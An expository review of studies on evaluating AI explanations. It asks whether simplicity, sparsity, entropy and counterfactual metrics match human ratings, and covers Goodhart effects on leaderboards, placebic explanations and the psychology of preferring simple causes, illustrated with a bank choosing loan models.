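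Measuring behaviour makes it harder for researchers to confirm what they already believe. For example, before collecting data, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their prediction that people would follow a clear, two-feature model more closely. Three experiments in a row failed to support it.

But researchers still choose the task and the cases. If the first apartment experiment had included only ordinary apartments, it would have found that a visible two-feature formula helped people predict the model and did no detectable harm. Some tasks are also too easy to test an explanation well. Gyevnar and Towers warn that participants may be able to guess an agent's next action, or complete a task with it, without using the explanation. Reusing other people's study designs would leave researchers less room to favour their own method. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly,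 summarises a seminar that aimed to develop such reusable designs.

Gyevnar and Towers want to measure how far an explanation can "affect or change human behaviour". This measure isn't enough for a bank, because a persuasive explanation of bad advice also changes behaviour. The bank would need to know the right answer for each application and count separately how often its officers followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

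To choose between its two models, the bank could have one group of officers decide past applications with the rule list and another with the forest and its three-feature summary. A third group could see the rule list's decisions without the rules, to test whether reading them matters, and a fourth could use a list of fifty rules, to test the effect of length. Every group should see some unusual applicants for whom the models are wrong. These may be hard to find, because the bank only knows whether people repaid if it lent to them. If it followed the rule list and wrongly declined someone, its records won't show the mistake.

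## Studies comparing metric scores with human ratings

If automatic metrics reliably matched people's ratings, a bank could score its explanations without running a new study for every model. Silva and colleagues, who compared eight ways of presenting the same advice, objected in 2022 that no one had shown this. They listed Rosenfeld's stability and complexity metrics among those that had "never been thoroughly tested or empirically validated with humans".

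The objection was a little too broad, since Slack and colleagues had already compared their operation count with people's speed and accuracy. But it was fair for Rosenfeld's metrics, which he published without an experiment. Silva and colleagues accept that studying every model with its real users would be prohibitively expensive, so they don't reject cheaper measures, but they want researchers to test them first.

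Researchers have since tested several metrics this way. They score a set of explanations with each metric, ask people to rate the same explanations, and check whether the scores agree with the ratings.

### Seven metrics for "what if" explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to a case that would have led the model to a different output, such as "We would have approved you with four credit inquiries instead of six." Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, generated such explanations for a black-box model on three tasks: predicting whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then scored 85 of the explanations with seven common metrics.

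| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | How large the changes are in total |
| Closeness | How far the changed case is from real cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
| Oracle score | How strongly the model and a second model both favour the new output |
| Trust score | Whether the changed case is nearer to real cases of its new class than to others |
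| Completeness | How much of the importance assigned by SHAP falls on the changed features |

The simplicity metric here, sparsity, is confusingly named because a high score means many changes. An explanation that changes only the applicant's inquiries scores 1, and one that also lowers her card balances scores 2.

The 167 participants, recruited online, each rated twelve explanations. They said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers to the five questions were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

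Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with ratings of overall quality. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations, including the one for sparsity, were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results differed greatly between tasks. For mushrooms, sparsity and three other metrics had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with ratings of detail, satisfaction and overall quality. For weight categories, most correlations were positive, and diversity, trust score and completeness reached 0.37 to 0.52 with several of the ratings. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Opposite effects can cancel out when researchers pool the data, so the number of changes may still matter in some tasks even though the pooled result for sparsity was near zero. But a bank couldn't take a rule about the number of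 changes from one task and apply it to another.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms, but they may have this backwards. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers did not reverse the scale, a negative correlation with sparsity means that explanations with *more* changes got better ratings. The correlations would be equally strong either way, but the mushroom result is poor evidence that people like short explanations unless the direction is clear.

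### Why combining the metrics did not help

A combination of metrics might predict human ratings better than any single metric, because each may capture a small part of what people value. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, with five types of prediction model. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the ratings, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse predictions.

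Linear models averaged −1.25. Random forests did best but still averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the case the paper shows in detail, the best forest used three metrics and reached 0.33, but that was the best of 127 attempts, and the average was 0.07. Adding a fifth, sixth or seventh metric made the predictions worse.

This result counts against composite scores like the one Rosenfeld suggests, but the test was hard to pass. Each task had only 25 or 30 explanations, so a model with seven metrics was fitted to just 20 to 24 of them at a time and would easily have fitted chance patterns. The explanations also received very similar ratings, with a typical spread of 0.22 points on the four-point scale, which left little variation for any metric to predict. Participants often disagreed with each other as well. A larger study might find a combination that works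 moderately well.

Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric good enough to replace people should show a large effect, which their study could have detected. That seems right. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 for a single task, and a metric with a much weaker correlation would often rank two explanations in the wrong order.

### What people call simple and what makes sense to them

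The entropy score from Bhatt and colleagues, which is low when a few features have most of the importance, is still used. For example, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies it to explanations of hate-speech detectors. In *Simplicity is not as simple as you think* (2025), Sinha, Mickus and colleagues tested it on explanations that give each word of a text an importance score. The explanations came from 24 versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text.

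In one test, three annotators saw pairs of explanations for the same sentence. For each pair, they chose which was simpler, which emphasised the words they themselves would have paid attention to, and which was easier to make sense of. The table shows how well the annotators' choices correlated with each other and with low entropy.

| Choice | Between annotators | With low entropy |
|---|---|---|
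| Simpler | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Emphasises the right words | 0.21 to 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Easier to make sense of | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.22 |

The entropy score measures something that people recognise as simplicity, but the simpler explanation was often not the one that made more sense. The annotators also agreed far less about which explanation made more sense than about which was simpler, and no single score can match all three when they disagree. These numbers are rough because there were only three annotators.

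Sinha and colleagues add three warnings about rewarding low entropy.

On all four datasets, the best-performing classifier produced more complex explanations than the worst-performing one, by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. A bank that chose the black box with the simplest explanations could end up with one of the worse models. Every model in the comparison was a neural network, so this trade-off is different from the one between inherently interpretable models and black boxes.

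Simple explanations also appeared where people found the task hard. Sinha and colleagues used a dataset in which many people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. For 67 of 72 classifiers, the complexity of the model's explanation was not reliably related to how much people disagreed about the answer. For the other five, the correlation was at most 0.12. Similarly, the explanation for a borderline loan application could name one clear reason and give the loan officer no hint that the case was close.

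The evidence for the third warning, which is about human reasons, is mixed. The researchers compared explanations with the words that annotators had marked as their reasons for calling a post hateful. The abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* states that simpler explanations need not align with these reasons, while a heading on the poster states that they tend to. The results support either statement, depending on how the researchers merged the marks of three annotators. With the strictest method, simpler explanations were much closer to the human reasons (an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.10 for a shuffled baseline). With the loosest, the correlation was 0.27, hardly better than the 0.23 for its shuffled baseline, so much of the apparent agreement there has nothing to do with which words people chose.

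### When a score becomes a target

A metric that matches human ratings today may stop matching them once developers optimise for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on the public HotpotQA leaderboard. Systems answer each question from ten Wikipedia articles and, as an explanation, select the sentences that support the answer. The official score compares both the answer and the sentences with those that human annotators chose.

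The researchers collected the outputs of ten real systems and constructed five artificial ones. They had 75 crowdworkers rate them, five for each system. Then they calculated the correlation between official scores and human ratings for systems submitted within a twelve-month window, and moved the window forward through time. The correlation was moderately positive at first, then declined, and for some ratings became negative.

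This fits Goodhart's law, but with only ten systems spread over about three years, each window contains very few. The correlation could also have fallen without anyone exploiting the score, if later systems scored so close together that the differences between them reflected little about quality.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2024), provide more direct evidence that scores can be gamed. They studied two popular metrics that measure how a prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed or when only those words are kept. They dramatically raised a model's scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test cases.

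A rule count would be even easier to game. The bank's first two rules both decline applicants, so a developer could join them with "or" to cut the count from five to four. Rosenfeld's R would fall by one λ, but the list would be no easier to read. The bank can expect developers to do this if it pays them to lower R, though they have little reason to if it uses R only to compare finished models.

### Length and ratings on the leaderboard

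Schuff and colleagues also included two measures of explanation length, the number of sentences and the number of words. When they grouped all the scores and ratings by how closely they correlated, the two length measures formed their own group, which contained none of the human ratings. On this evidence, an explanation's length is a poor indicator of whether people find it useful, consistent or easy to use.

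One artificial system gave the correct answers but returned every sentence from all ten articles as its explanation. Another gave the same answers with only the relevant sentences. The official score is lower when an explanation includes surplus sentences, so the first system got 0.12 and the second a perfect 1.00. Yet people rated the first slightly more usable, at 0.86 compared with 0.83. With five raters per system, this difference could easily be chance. But if concise explanations were much better for users, people would probably have rated the second system higher.

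Part of the reason may be that the raters wanted to check the answer, and extra context helps with that. An applicant who has received a refusal letter doesn't need 40 more facts about her file for that purpose.

Other comparisons that Schuff and colleagues review also found weak agreement. In a 2021 study of written explanations for answers about pictures, the best of ten automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. In another study from the same year, the best of eleven scores reached 0.39, although the correlation between two different human ratings of the same explanations was 0.82. Most of these scores compare a text with a reference text, so they measure similarity rather than brevity. They may fail partly because a question can have several good explanations. Jansen and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations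 in Multi-Hop Inference* that such scores underestimated quality by up to 36 percent compared with expert judgement.

Automatic scores in the leaderboard study were much better at measuring whether the *answer* was right, and these scores were closely related to people's own ratings of correctness. This suggests that automatic scoring works when there is a definite fact to check, as with accuracy or fidelity, but works badly for measuring how well an explanation suits its reader.

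### One cause or several

Psychologists studied the preference for simple explanations long before anyone scored AI systems on it. In an experiment Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could have caused both symptoms, or two other diseases could have caused one each. Participants tended to prefer the single disease. Silva and colleagues summarise her work as showing that people accept a more complex explanation only when all its parts are highly probable.

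Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people may have this preference because they use simplicity as a clue to what is likely. If each disease affects one person in 1,000 and they occur independently, one disease is 1,000 times likelier than a particular pair. But the clue can mislead if the single disease is much rarer. If it affects only one person in ten million, the pair is ten times likelier. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, which reports two studies with 766 people, also concludes that people rely on simplicity to judge correctly, not to save effort.

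If that is right, the preference gives little support to metrics that reward short explanations. The alien's doctor has to guess the cause, but the bank knows which rule declined the applicant, so a list of five rules is no likelier to be "true" than a list of ten. Readers of a post-hoc explanation do have to wonder whether it is correct. But in Selbæk and Hammer's experiment with deliberately damaged explanations, the simpler-looking version was usually the false one, so readers who treat simplicity as a sign of truth would trust the wrong explanation.

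Simplicity in Lombrozo's sense also means few causes, which isn't the same as few rules or words. The single disease explains more than either of the other diseases does. A three-feature summary that omits most of the reasons for the forest's predictions is short but lacks this advantage.

Zemla and colleagues found the opposite preference in 2017. When they asked people about explanations of everyday events, people preferred those with several causes. Zemla and colleagues think people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests instead that people have learned that such events usually have several causes. It also notes that everyday explanations are more nuanced than the usual experimental material. People know a lot about why prices rise, for example, but nothing about alien diseases.

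The two findings are compatible on either reading. People seem to want an explanation to give about as many causes as they think the event had. An applicant who believes that loan decisions depend on many things may distrust a letter that gives a single reason, even if the bank did decline her under a single rule in its list.

The number of causes may not be what matters most. Zemla and colleagues also found that people gave better ratings to explanations that were well articulated and internally coherent. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) generated explanations at different levels of detail by shortening chains of causes step by step. Satisfaction depended on whether the causes fitted together, and they argue that what matters is which types of cause a person needs in a given situation. These findings fit the view of Wachowiak and colleagues that no universal rule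 holds, including a fixed λ that a bank applies to every task and every reader. The mushroom and weight-category results also fit this view, whichever direction the rating scale ran.

### People can be satisfied with nothing

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard that a metric should meet, but people sometimes rate an explanation highly when they have learned nothing from it.

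Psychologists call such explanations *placebic*, after the placebo. The idea goes back to 1978 experiments by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. For example, a bank might say, "We declined your application because it did not meet our lending criteria."

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebic explanations on a task with right answers. People in the United States can choose when to start drawing Social Security, the state pension, and the best age depends on factors such as how long they will live and whether they are married. The 189 participants, in three groups of 63, practised choosing the best ages for ten imaginary people or couples. After each choice, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw only that, one also got a placebic explanation, and one also got an explanation with a usable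 reason, which the researchers call actionable.

For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable one was that the person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. All groups then did ten more cases without help.

| Explanation | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
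|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones. The difference in errors between the actionable group and the group given no explanation could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), but the actionable group earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses. Placebic explanations had no detectable benefit.

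Despite this difference, the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent that gave the explanations differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, the margin the researchers had set for equivalence. Satisfaction was also unrelated to how well people did in the test.

Some results were less damaging to ratings. Two of the three questions about the agent asked whether people had enjoyed it, so they hardly tested the explanations. On the questions about whether the explanations had helped, the researchers could establish neither a difference nor equivalence, and people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But participants saw their results before they filled in the survey, so those who had done well may have credited the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that a placebic explanation would satisfy people more than no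 explanation, but it did not.

Simplicity metrics would not have identified the empty (placebic) explanations either. A word count slightly favours the placebic text for the single person (14 words, against 16 for the actionable text) but favours the actionable text for a couple with short lives (19 words, against 33 for the placebic text).

Schuff and colleagues cite two further reasons for caution. In a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others, people rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. In a 2012 study by Scharrer and others, laypeople who read easy scientific arguments were more convinced by them, and more inclined to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge, than people who read difficult ones. The second result makes it especially hard to justify simplicity metrics with ratings, since people might rate a simple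 explanation highly because it persuades them, whether or not it should.

### What a weak correlation counts against

Whether a weak correlation with human ratings matters depends on what the metric is for. People can't judge fidelity well, so a mismatch with their ratings isn't evidence against a fidelity metric. The same is true of several of the seven counterfactual metrics. Closeness, for instance, measures whether the changed case resembles real ones, which is useful to know even if participants don't notice it.

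Weak correlations with human ratings count more against simplicity metrics, because the main reason for using these metrics is that people are supposed to find short explanations easier. If people don't rate short explanations as better, that reason is weaker. Yet the ratings in these studies mostly measured whether explanations *seemed* good. A sparse counterfactual could get mediocre ratings and still be the one that an applicant remembers and acts on, and none of the rating studies checked this. The weak correlations therefore show that sparsity, entropy and length are poor measures of perceived quality, but not whether they predict what people understand or decide.

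They also concern only the length of explanations. In all three comparisons that used size metrics, the explanations described black boxes, so no participant rated an inherently interpretable model. None of these studies compared Rosenfeld's D with human judgement or examined whether people value being able to read the model itself.

Schuff and colleagues recommend comparing automatic scores both with what people say and with what they do, such as how long they take and how well they decide with the system's help. They also recommend repeating the comparison periodically, because a metric can lose its value, and treating each result as valid only for the kind of people who took part.
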